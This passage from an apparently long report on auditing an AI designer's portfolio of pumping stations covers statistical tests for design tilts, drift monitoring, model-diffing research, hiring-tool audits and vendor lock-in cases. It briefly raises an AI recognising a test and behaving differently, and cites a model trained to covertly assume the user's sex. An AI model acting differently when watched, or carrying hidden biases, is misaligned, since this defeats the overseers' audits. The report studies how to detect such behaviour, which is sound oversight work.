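The figure of 780 designs applies to testing a single property named in advance. An auditor who tests 1,000 properties at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms even if the designer has no tilts. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The auditor then flags a property only if its result is significant at the 0.005% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search to 5% or less.

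The table gives the number of designs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point tilt in any one property, if the firms' rate for each property is 50%.

| Properties tested | Level for each test | Designs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 780 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1,330 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1,860 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 2,390 |
| 499,500 (every pair of 1,000 properties) | 0.00001% | 3,800 |

A search of 1,000 properties therefore needs about 2,400 stations, and only 2,000 exist. With 2,000, the auditor would have about a two in three chance of detecting the tilt in controllers. But the number of designs needed grows much more slowly than the number of properties searched. Searching 1,000 properties takes only about three times as many designs as testing one.

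False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the tilts the auditor reports, so it allows a few mistakes in a long list of findings. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, she calculates a p-value for each property, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one she observed. She ranks the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005%, the second with 0.010%, the third with 0.015%, and so on. She finds the last one below its limit and reports that property and all those earlier in the ranking.

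Suppose 40 of the 1,000 properties have real five-point tilts and the other 960 have none. With 2,000 stations, the Bonferroni correction would find about 27 of the 40, almost certainly with no false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method would find about 37, along with about two false ones. An inspector deciding where to look next can easily tolerate two false leads, but a regulator about to impose a fine should be stricter. If only one property had a tilt, the two methods would perform almost equally, because the threshold for the smallest p-value is the same in both.

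### Asking the designer for more designs

The number of pumping stations is limited, but an auditor can have an AI designer draw as many as she wants. She can send it invented or past specifications and count the controllers in the resulting designs, as in VIBENCH. This removes differences between customers, because she writes the requests herself. She can also change one detail at a time, such as the budget or the distance from the sea, to see what the choice of controller depends on.

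Repeated requests give less information than the same number of different requests. If she asks for the same station 780 times, she learns the designer's rate for that station very accurately and almost nothing about the others. If she asks for 156 stations five times each, she gets 780 designs, but the five answers for one station tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 780 designs are equivalent to $780/(1+4\times0.5)=260$ independent ones. Catal and colleagues allowed for this by keeping all five answers to a request together when they calculated their confidence intervals.

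These extra designs also differ from the ones that towns build. No town has accepted or rejected them, and the designer may respond differently to a bare specification than to a long discussion with a customer. An AI designer might recognise a test and behave differently, so the auditor should check that the rates in her experiment match those in the stations already built. If they don't, she should rely on the rates in the stations to judge what towns are getting.

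### Monitoring over time

A count of the whole portfolio can hide a change partway through. Suppose the AI designer chooses custom controllers for 45% of the first 1,000 stations. Its company then replaces the underlying model, and the rate rises to 55% for the next 1,000. The total is 1,000 custom controllers in 2,000 stations, the same number the firms would have chosen, so the audit finds no tilt.

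Factories have long used cumulative-sum charts to catch this kind of change. The auditor keeps a running score and updates it after each station. As calculated earlier, a custom controller multiplies the odds of a five-point tilt by 1.1, and a standard one multiplies them by 0.9. She takes the natural logarithms of these ratios so that she can add them, which gives a weight *w* of +0.095 for a custom controller and −0.105 for a standard one. The score *S* after station *t* is:

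$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+w_t)$$

The score can't fall below zero. Without that rule, the score would fall to about −15 over the first 1,000 stations and then take about 3,000 stations at the new rate to get back to zero.

If the auditor investigates whenever the score reaches 4, a designer that matches the firms will cause a false alarm roughly once in 11,000 stations. The score will reach 4 after about 620 stations on average for a designer with a five-point tilt, and after about 110 for one that jumped to 70%. A second chart with the signs reversed would cover tilts towards standard controllers, and would probably have caught the 45% rate within the first 1,000 stations.

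The weights should depend on the site. Otherwise a run of orders from towns with awkward sites could set off an alarm even though the designer's practice hadn't changed. If a tilt multiplies the odds of a custom controller by the same amount everywhere, the weight would be +0.12 at a simple site but only +0.04 at an awkward site, where firms usually choose a custom controller too.

Charts for many properties have the same problem as a search. With 1,000 charts and an alarm level of 4, about 150 would give a false alarm within 2,000 stations. To limit all 1,000 charts together to one false alarm per 11,000 stations, the auditor would have to raise the level to almost 11, and a chart would then need nearly 2,000 stations to detect a five-point tilt. She should therefore chart only a few properties whose consequences somebody already cares about.

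### Finding properties that nobody has named

These tests cover only the properties on the list. But a tilt can affect the world only through something in the designs. Technicians lose work because the stations contain less of the equipment they know, and an electricity network becomes overloaded because the pumps draw more power. A tilt with a large effect must therefore appear in some observable property. Naming that property is the hard part for the auditor, because counting it afterwards is fairly easy.

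One way to find names is to start from the effects. The maker of the standard controller will notice a fall in orders long before an auditor reaches the controller in the parts list. A technical college will know which courses have stopped filling. However, some effects appear only when it is too late to prevent them.

Researchers have also begun to automate the search. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of language models the same 1,000 requests from real users' conversations. In one of the methods they tested, another model read each pair of answers and described the differences. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group as a claim, for example that one version uses more tables. A judge model then checked the claims on 500 new requests.

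When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found undocumented changes. A direct count confirmed that the use of tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% and typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Nobody had to suggest tables in advance, but the rise in their use was large enough to be obvious in a few dozen answers, whereas a change from 50% to 55% takes hundreds to detect.

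The two methods missed a subtler difference that the researchers knew was there, between an ordinary model and a version trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Both methods did correctly detect that this version gave shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the 1,000 requests were likely to bring out the assumption, just as designs for inland towns can't show a tilt that appears only on the coast. Kempf and colleagues also point out that they can check the differences they find but can't tell how many they have missed.

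Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do more to rule out imaginary differences. One model proposes a difference after reading answers to some of the requests. Another then scores how well answers to different requests fit the description, without being told which model wrote them. Pope and colleagues keep a difference only if these scores separate the two models being compared clearly enough to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5%.

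One test of the method compared a model told to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without that instruction. The method identified the persona in all four runs for every persona. A persona affects almost everything a model writes, so this is strong evidence that the method finds large differences but weak evidence about small ones.

A third approach compares the internal workings of models instead of their answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes this comparison as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which researchers must then validate in other ways. It might uncover a tendency that only a few requests trigger, but an auditor would need access to the models' internals, which the AI designer's company may refuse.

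These studies compared text, so an auditor would have to adapt their methods to drawings and parts lists. She could ask a model to list differences between the AI designer's stations and the firms' stations at the same sites, then check whether those differences also appear at other sites. Someone would still have to decide which differences could affect people.

### Small groups, hidden preferences and scattered records

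Some tilts may be confined to the few designs that matter most. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 stations serve major cities, and the AI designer gives all 20 a custom controller but matches the firms everywhere else. That adds only ten custom controllers, or half a percentage point, and an audit that pooled all stations would need about 78,000 stations to detect it. The pattern is obvious if the auditor looks at the cities alone, because a designer with no tilt would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing custom controllers for all 20.

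A smaller tilt in the cities would be much harder to confirm. If 14 of the 20 stations had custom controllers, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. With no more major cities to count, the auditor would have to send the designer similar specifications and count the results.

Hidden differences between customers can make the comparison unfair even in a very large portfolio, because more data only makes the estimate more precise. For example, towns that like custom controllers might be slightly more likely to hire the AI designer but mention the preference only in conversation. If this raised the designer's rate of custom controllers by one percentage point, an audit of 20,000 stations would report a tilt about four times in five, even though the designer only did what its customers wanted.

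The records may also be scattered. If 40 inspection companies have each examined 50 stations, each company alone has only about a 10% chance of detecting the five-point tilt. Without sharing any plans, the companies could run the test on their combined totals if each reported how many stations of each type it had inspected and how many had custom controllers. This works only for properties the companies have agreed to count, because searching for new ones requires the designs themselves.

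The companies would also have to know which model produced each design. Two design services with different names may use the same model, and if the auditor treats them as separate designers, she may find too little evidence of a tilt in either. Each record should therefore include the model and its version as well as the name of the service.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires something close to a portfolio audit. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The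 women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets a common rule of thumb in American employment law, though Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum.

Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their tools fall under it. An AI designer's company could avoid audits in a similar way if it could decide which of its products counted as designs.

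Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits in 44 reports. They knew of no central archive, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Many reports gave no version number for the tool, so when results changed between years, readers couldn't tell whether the tool had changed too. An auditor of pumping stations would have the same trouble after a model update.

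The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling is the purpose of a portfolio audit, but Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had published the report. Employers can set different pass marks for the same tool, so a reassuring average may be a poor guide to any one of them. When auditors lacked real data, the law let them use test data instead, and some used scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about the tool.

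Missing information was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found that if all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They consider this extreme case unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

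Gaps of this kind could easily undermine an audit of the 2,000 stations. Suppose 200 have no record of the controller, and 990 of the other 1,800, or 55%, have a custom one. The true rate for the whole portfolio could be anywhere from 49.5%, if none of the missing 200 are custom, to 59.5%, if all of them are, so the tilt might not exist.

An audit can also miss a difference by using the wrong measure. For tools that score applicants, audits under Local Law 144 compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the measure, argues that it can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, half of each group might score above the median while one group takes nearly all the places in the top tenth. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the other group has almost no chance of an interview,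 but the audit reports that the groups are equal.

Enforcement has also been weak. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city department responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the department.

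Complaints are a poor way to find patterns, though better telephone lines would help, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision, just as a town sees only one pumping station. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department received very few complaints, and that breaches often come to light only in structured reviews. The department may now be better able to carry out such reviews. It has gained money, staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

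### Platform audits and access for researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms and search engines first responsible for finding their own systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues list the four categories of risk these companies must consider: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on public debate and elections, and harm to children and public well-being. The companies must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their duties under the Act. A platform could pass the audit by carrying out its assessment properly, even if neither it nor the auditor had thought to look for an important pattern.

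The Act lists these risks without defining "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues describe several criticisms of this approach, including that it leaves unclear whether a company must assess, for example, its whole platform or only its recommendations. Experts from different fields can also model the same risk in incompatible ways, and there is no agreed method for choosing between them. A tilt is defined more precisely, but someone must still judge whether a given tilt is a risk.

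The Act's rules on access to data may be a more useful model for overseeing AI designers. Independent researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that a very large platform doesn't publish, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. A detailed procedure for these requests has been in force since October 2025. A similar right to examine an AI designer's portfolio would let outsiders look for properties that neither the designer's company nor its customers had thought to count.

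Towns might reasonably object to strangers studying the plans for their sewage works. Researchers could examine the designs on a secure computer and take away only the totals, which would protect individual towns and still allow a broad search. The designer's company could provide the designs most easily, because it may already have a copy of each.

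## What it means for a design to depend on its designer

A portfolio audit could show that 1,100 of the 2,000 towns have custom controllers, but not what a town would have to do when one breaks. Testing premise 5, that some tilts make owners depend on the designer, requires looking at maintenance as well as parts lists.

Designer dependence is the extra cost or delay of having anyone else repair or change a design. It can differ from one repair to the next. Suppose the AI designer could fix a software fault in a station's controller for £2,000, but another firm would need £10,000 because it would first have to work out how the program runs. The dependence for that repair is £8,000. For a blocked pump at the same station, it may be zero because any fitter can clear it.

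The comparison must use what the work costs the designer, not what the designer's company charges. If the company charged £9,900 for the repair that costs the designer £2,000, the town would pay almost the same whoever did the job, and someone comparing only the invoices would wrongly conclude that the town was free to choose.

### Where dependence comes from

The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls a similar condition "vendor lock". GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) covers five weapon systems already known to have data problems. All five relied on particular suppliers for some maintenance because the military lacked technical data or the right to use it. Dependence can have other sources, as the table shows for a pumping station.

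| Source | Example | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documentation | The manual explains how to run the controller but not how to change its program | Give an outside technician the manual and a fault to fix |
| Unusual construction | The program has a full manual, but its structure is unfamiliar to other engineers | Time an outsider making a small change |
| Proprietary parts or tools | One company makes the only device that reads the fault codes | Ask other suppliers for quotes |
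| Legal restrictions | The town may run the software but not alter it | Have a lawyer read the licence |
| Technical locks | The controller won't start after someone else replaces a part | Have an outsider replace a part, then restart it |
| Lost skills | The last local technicians who knew this equipment have retired | Count the firms willing to bid for repairs |

Removing one source of dependence may achieve little if others remain. A maintainer of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small U.S. warship, told GAO that for some systems, such as the diesel engines, the manufacturer had the rights to the spare parts, special tools and technical data. Lost skills are different because they can make an owner dependent years later, even if the station has not changed.

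The towns' twelve acceptance tests include none of these checks. They measure whether the station works on the day of approval, and a station can pump perfectly without a manual. Requiring a manual helps, but officials may check only that it has arrived. One contract for the Stryker, an armoured vehicle, produced at least 1,274 items of data, and officials weren't sure whether they had reviewed everything they received. For the F/A-18 fighter, two people sampled 5% of each delivery and rejected about 80% of deliveries for improper markings, but correct markings don't show that a mechanic could follow the drawings.

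The U.S. military's standard for technical data has a more useful requirement. At the most detailed level, a competent manufacturer must be able to reproduce the item without going back to the original designer. A town could ask for the same and pay an outside firm to try a few repairs before approval, but it might not benefit from the expense for ten years.

### What it costs to leave

Economists call the expense of changing suppliers a switching cost. Suppose the AI designer's company maintains a town's controller for a fair price of £10,000 a year. Another firm would charge the same, plus £60,000 at the start to learn or rewrite the software. If *S* is the switching cost, *n* the number of years the station has left and *r* the interest rate, the largest constant surcharge the town would pay each year before leaving became cheaper is:

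$$m=\frac{S\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

At an interest rate of 5%, a switching cost of £60,000 gives these figures:

| Years left | Largest yearly surcharge |
|---|---|
| 30 | £3,900 |
| 15 | £5,800 |
| 5 | £13,900 |
| 2 | £32,300 |

The payments in each row are worth £60,000 today. The surcharge is higher for an old station because the town has fewer years to recover the cost of leaving. The town would also put up with some poor service to avoid that cost. If each day the station is out of action costs £1,000 for tankers to carry away the sewage, a town with 15 years left would tolerate almost six extra days a year before changing firms would save it money.

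Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe this as market power that a supplier gains after the sale. They point out that suppliers compete for it beforehand, through introductory offers and price wars, and that this can adequately replace ordinary competition. If two designers each expected to collect £60,000 from a town later, each might cut its initial price by up to £60,000 to win the order, and the town would be no worse off. This protects the town only if at least two designers bid. The discount also compensates the town for higher bills later, but doesn't make it easier to switch to another designer.

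Switching costs total £66 million across the 1,100 towns. If 50 firms had each designed 40 stations, half with custom controllers, each firm would have had 20 towns depending on it, with combined switching costs of £1.2 million. The AI designer used 100 more custom controllers than the 50 firms would have used together, but these account for only £6 million of the £66 million.

However, a large portfolio can also attract competitors. Suppose the AI designer's controllers all use similar software, and a maintenance firm could learn it for £600,000 and then take over each station for £5,000. To cover its costs, the firm would have to charge ten customers £65,000 each, which is no improvement, but it could charge a hundred customers £11,000 each. The uniformity that gives 2,000 stations a common point of failure can therefore make them cheaper to maintain, but only if enough towns switch together,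 since no town gains by switching first.

### From repairs to later decisions

After ten years, a town might want to monitor its station remotely. The AI designer's company already knows the software, while a rival would have to spend £60,000 learning it. The company can therefore bid almost £60,000 more than the rival would need to charge without that expense, and still win. The new equipment will have unmeasured properties, and may add more software that only the company understands.

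The town's official can still reject the upgrade, but switching to another designer would now carry a £60,000 penalty that didn't apply when the town first ordered the station. Her approval is a weaker control than it was, even though the procedure hasn't changed.

The town may also still depend on the designer when it replaces the station, because its operators may know only that designer's screens and neighbouring stations may exchange data in that designer's format. A committee revising the national standard would face a similar problem, because it needs to know how each change would affect existing stations. If only the designer's company knows this, the other committee members will find it hard to challenge the company's objections. The standard could then extend the designer's choices to stations designed by others, as happened with Stephenson's railway gauge.

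### The Newag trains

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, supplied Impuls passenger trains to several regional railways. One railway, Koleje Dolnośląskie, hired an independent workshop, SPS, to service four trains, but SPS couldn't start them afterwards. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* reports that SPS faced a penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €0.5 million). The railway sent the trains back to Newag, which fixed the fault for an additional payment.

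Hackaday's *Polish train manufacturer threatens hackers who unbricked their trains* (2023) dates the first failures after servicing to 2021, and a Polish trade publication reported the unexplained faults in June 2022. One working train stopped when SPS coupled it to a stalled one, according to RailTarget, and another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of production documentation didn't mention one. SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a Polish hacker group, to investigate.

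In December 2023 the news site Onet published findings that Newag trains had failed to start after maintenance by other companies or after travelling a million kilometres, and that several wouldn't start after 21 November 2022. Newag denied deliberately blocking its trains and called the allegations baseless, according to Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains*. *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), Newag's chronology of the dispute, says the company can't take responsibility for anomalies caused by unauthorised interference and hacking.

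Hacking is a poor explanation for the original failures, because the trains had stopped before SPS hired the hackers. Woźniak also reports in *Newag admits* that Newag has accepted that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software. A mistake by SPS could still have disabled its four trains, though the failure in Szczecin makes this less likely. This evidence does not establish who put the conditions into the software, or why.

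Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. The case opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag demanding almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), according to Woźniak. Competition and law enforcement authorities were also due to investigate the affair. The outcomes of the lawsuit and investigations were still unclear in October 2026. Even if Newag loses, the potential cost of a lawsuit may make other workshops hesitate to examine a manufacturer's software.

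The dependence came to light only when somebody other than Newag serviced the trains. The railway might have discovered the problem with outside maintenance if it had asked an independent workshop to service one train before accepting it. But no ordinary acceptance test would have covered a million kilometres or run until the date when several trains stopped.

The dispute hasn't stopped Newag from winning orders. In September 2026 the national operator PKP Intercity ordered 32 more Newag locomotives under a contract that includes maintenance, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowe lokomotywy dla PKP Intercity. Będą jeździć także do Berlina i Wiednia*. Agreeing on maintenance terms when buying a train limits what the manufacturer can charge later, but doesn't make it easier for another workshop to do the work.

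### The F-35

The F-35, a fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies, shows that an owner can become dependent on a designer without any hidden mechanism that locks it in. When the U.S. government awarded the development contract in 2001, it didn't buy the technical data that would let other companies compete for later work. According to Inside Defense, the government's approach gave Lockheed Martin control of the whole programme, including the intellectual property. The programme's acquisition strategy said that buying suitable data after awarding the contract might be "prohibitively expensive". In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that the government didn't know what data it owned, what else it needed or how much that would cost.

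GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) reports that military mechanics had no access to the main contractor's database of part numbers. All 14 bases that answered a question about this relied on contractors for part numbers to some extent, and three always had to ask. During one deployment, a unit had to bring a manufacturer's representative to its ship by helicopter to repair an ejection seat. Officials at one repair depot told GAO that the manuals were rarely detailed enough for staff to fix a component or learn how to fix it.

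The military had skilled people. Its depots repaired components faster than the manufacturers did, yet 73% of components went back to the manufacturers in March 2023. The armed services also had staff who could maintain aircraft software, but they didn't have the source code they needed for the F-35. But programme officials said that setting up repair depots had historically been delayed mainly because the armed services hadn't funded them.

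The contractor also gained influence over decisions. It planned and managed the most complex maintenance, while government depots supplied buildings and labour, much as subcontractors would. Defence officials told GAO that this arrangement left the government with "limited decision-making ability" over critical parts of the work.

In fiscal year 2025, U.S. F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44% of the time, down from 67% in 2021, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Parts shortages, corrosion and late software all contributed, so these figures don't measure the effect of missing data. But GAO found that a new plan to improve readiness, which needs $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend, doesn't address the long-standing problem of access to data. In March 2026, all seven recommendations from the 2023 report were still open or only partly addressed.

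This dependence was predictable from the 2001 acquisition strategy, but its effects became clear only when mechanics tried to make repairs. Officials told GAO that a buyer has the most leverage early on. A buyer can also have some later if it still has an order to place. The U.S. Navy got a full set of technical data for the F/A-18 when it bought the last aircraft. The Army got a full set for a new Stryker weapon by favouring bidders who offered more data rights. It still pays the main contractor about $534 million over five years for technical support on the basic vehicle. A town that buys one pumping station every thirty years has nearly all its leverage before it approves the design.

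### A better design that only its designer can maintain

Suppose an AI designer offers a station that saves the town £20,000 a year compared with any station that other firms could maintain. Nobody else can repair it at any price, so the town can leave the designer only by replacing the station with an ordinary one for £500,000. Under the definition used here, the town is completely dependent on the designer. That seems right, because dependence describes the owner's position, not the quality of the design.

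A better design gives its designer a stronger hold over the town. With 15 years left, the company could add about £68,000 a year to its bill before replacing the station became cheaper, and £20,000 of that comes from the saving the town would lose by replacing it. The town should therefore agree a maintenance price before it approves the design. With a reliable agreement, choosing the dependent station would be reasonable, and a rule against all dependence would make the town worse off.

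The definition works less well for an AI designer that is simply very fast. Suppose the AI can repair its own station in one hour. Another firm would need ten hours to repair that station and nine to repair an ordinary one with the same fault. By the definition, the town's dependence is nine hours, although only one of them is due to anything unusual in the design. A better manual might save that hour but could do little about the other eight. An investigator should therefore also measure how long outsiders take to repair an ordinary design, or she could blame the design for a delay that comes mostly from the difference in speed.

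A price agreement also can't help if the designer's company closes or withdraws the AI. If that would cost the town £500,000, the saving of £20,000 a year is worth the risk only if the chance of it happening is below 4% a year, so the town should accept the station if the chance is 2%.

But if 1,000 towns accept for the same reason, they will all lose their designer at once. With 2,000 stations that each last thirty years, builders normally replace about 67 a year, so replacing 1,000 at that rate would take 15 years. Each town's estimate of £500,000 would then be much too low, because the town assumed that a builder would be available.

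## Whether people or other AI systems can maintain what an AI designed

A thousand towns that lose their designer at once will need builders only if nobody else can repair their stations. If a local firm or another company's AI could take over the software cheaply, most of their dependence on the designer would disappear. The best evidence comes from computer programs, because researchers can give the same program to many people and time how long they take to change it.

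### A trial with new developers

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI*, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They published their plan before collecting any data. In the first phase, about half the participants added a feature to a small web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI help. Forty worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

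The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest, but individual times varied so much that chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.56). The finished programs were also similar in quality, averaging 8.49 for the AI-assisted group and 8.44 for the other on CodeHealth, an automatic score from 1 to 10 that falls when a program contains structures known to make code hard to follow.

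Both groups worked on code that someone else had written, so the trial compares how hard it is for outsiders to take over code written with and without AI help. On this evidence, AI help did not make the code noticeably harder to take over.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is more than a fifth of the other group's median time. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. They had 75, which lowered the chance to about 57%.

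The AI had also designed very little of the code the new developers read, because the application already had about 2,500 lines and the median AI-assisted solution added 123. The trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents that work through a whole task by themselves were common.

One participant in the first phase did come close to using such an agent. This participant let an AI tool do most of the work, steering it like a new colleague, and added 3,094 lines. The result had the highest CodeHealth score of all, 9.12, and its tests covered 98% of the code. But nobody in the second phase submitted an extension of that program, so the trial can't show whether a stranger would have found it easy to change.

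### Tidy code that is harder to change

Newer work has tested agents over longer periods. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from eight companies on 100 maintenance tasks. In each task, agents start with an old version of a real software project and work toward the version its human developers had reached, on average, 233 days and 71 recorded changes later. One agent studies the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, another changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

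The scoring method is designed to detect early decisions that cause trouble later. Let $n(c)$ be the number of tests that a version *c* of the program passes, with $c_0$ the starting version and $c_*$ the human developers' later one. As long as the program is no worse than at the start, its progress is the share of the gap that the agents have closed:

$$a(c)=\frac{n(c)-n(c_0)}{n(c_*)-n(c_0)}$$

If $a_i$ is the progress after round *i*, the final score, *e*, is a weighted average over all *N* rounds:

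$$e=\frac{\gamma a_1+\gamma^2 a_2+\dots+\gamma^N a_N}{\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^N}$$

When *γ* is 1, every round counts equally, and when it is larger, later rounds count more. Suppose a hasty agent's progress over three rounds is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 because its early work keeps breaking, while a careful agent's is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both score 0.6 if *γ* = 1, but if *γ* = 2, the hasty agent scores 0.51 and the careful one 0.69.

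As *γ* rose, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell in the ranking, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climbed. How easy a program is to change later may therefore depend on which AI wrote it, and a customer who tests the program only on the day of approval can't measure how easy it will be to change.

Most of the models, in more than three-quarters of the tasks, broke something that had been working. Only two models, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, avoided this in more than half of them. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so these early 2026 figures probably understate current models' abilities.

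Chen and colleagues also compared the models' code with the human developers' code on the tasks that the models solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, which checks conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, which penalises complicated logic. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers used the extra lines to organise the code for future work. Neat formatting is easier to notice than tangled logic, so a customer who glances at an AI's program may get too favourable an impression of it.

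Automatic scores are only a rough guide to how long a repair will take, though, and different scores give conflicting results. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's solutions to programming puzzles had fewer bugs than human solutions, and estimated that they would take less effort to fix. But the human solutions came from puzzle and competition websites, where programmers have little reason to write code that others can maintain. Borg and colleagues found almost no difference in CodeHealth. They cite earlier work in which CodeHealth predicted expert judgments better than a version of the maintainability index, but Borg works for the company behind CodeHealth.

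There is also some evidence from ordinary software projects. Borg and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which He and colleagues examined 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to see what happened after developers adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. The developers produced code much faster, but the code became substantially more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checkers.

### Who understands the program

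Even a well-written program can leave its owner dependent if nobody knows how it works. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understand code they produced with an AI. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat program, and read the instructions for a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and timed the participants as they looked for the errors.

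| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People who had written the code with the AI took about nine seconds longer to find each error than those who had written it alone, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People who had never worked on the code took more than twice as long as those who had written it with the AI. The AI cut the average time for writing the code from almost 25 minutes to less than 15, saving much more than the time lost in looking for four errors.

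The comparison with unseen code is inexact because the researchers planted five errors in it and four in the others. An AI had also written the ready-made solutions for two of the three tasks, so the experiment can't show whether strangers find human code easier to understand.

A town that only approves a finished station is like someone who has never seen the code. The participants who used the AI wrote the requests, read the answers and corrected mistakes, and probably learned something from each step. An agent that does the whole job removes most of these steps. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code.

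Some people also stop checking once the program works. Ten participants told Oertel and colleagues that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One recalled thinking, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, calls the loss of a team's shared understanding "cognitive debt". In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she describes a student team in her course whose project stalled in the eighth week, when simple changes started to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that nobody could explain why the team had made certain decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

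She distinguishes this from "intent debt", which builds up when nobody records the goals and reasons behind a system. People can often relearn how a program works by studying it, but they may never recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Suppose a station's controller waits four minutes before starting the second pump. An engineer can find the delay in the code, but can't tell from it whether the delay protects an old pipe from a pressure surge or was an arbitrary choice. If a firm had designed the station, the town could have asked the engineer who chose the delay.

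*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other informal sources on this problem. It found that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while a program works and passes its tests, and that developers then report that maintenance and debugging are harder. The researchers found the sources by searching for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so the sources can't show how common the problem is, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

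Some developers have stopped trying to understand the code and let an AI maintain it. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build coding agents, and surveyed 80 people who do similar work. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another said that when a bug appears in code nobody understands, the developers ask an AI to find and fix it, then run the tests again.

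Only 53.9% of survey respondents who rated this practice considered it effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices. Lyu and colleagues point out that it keeps the work moving but makes the team more dependent on AI. Their interviewees' doubts are more convincing because people who build coding agents might be expected to be enthusiastic about them. The interviewees may also have met the problem earlier than most developers, since 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies.

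### More custom code

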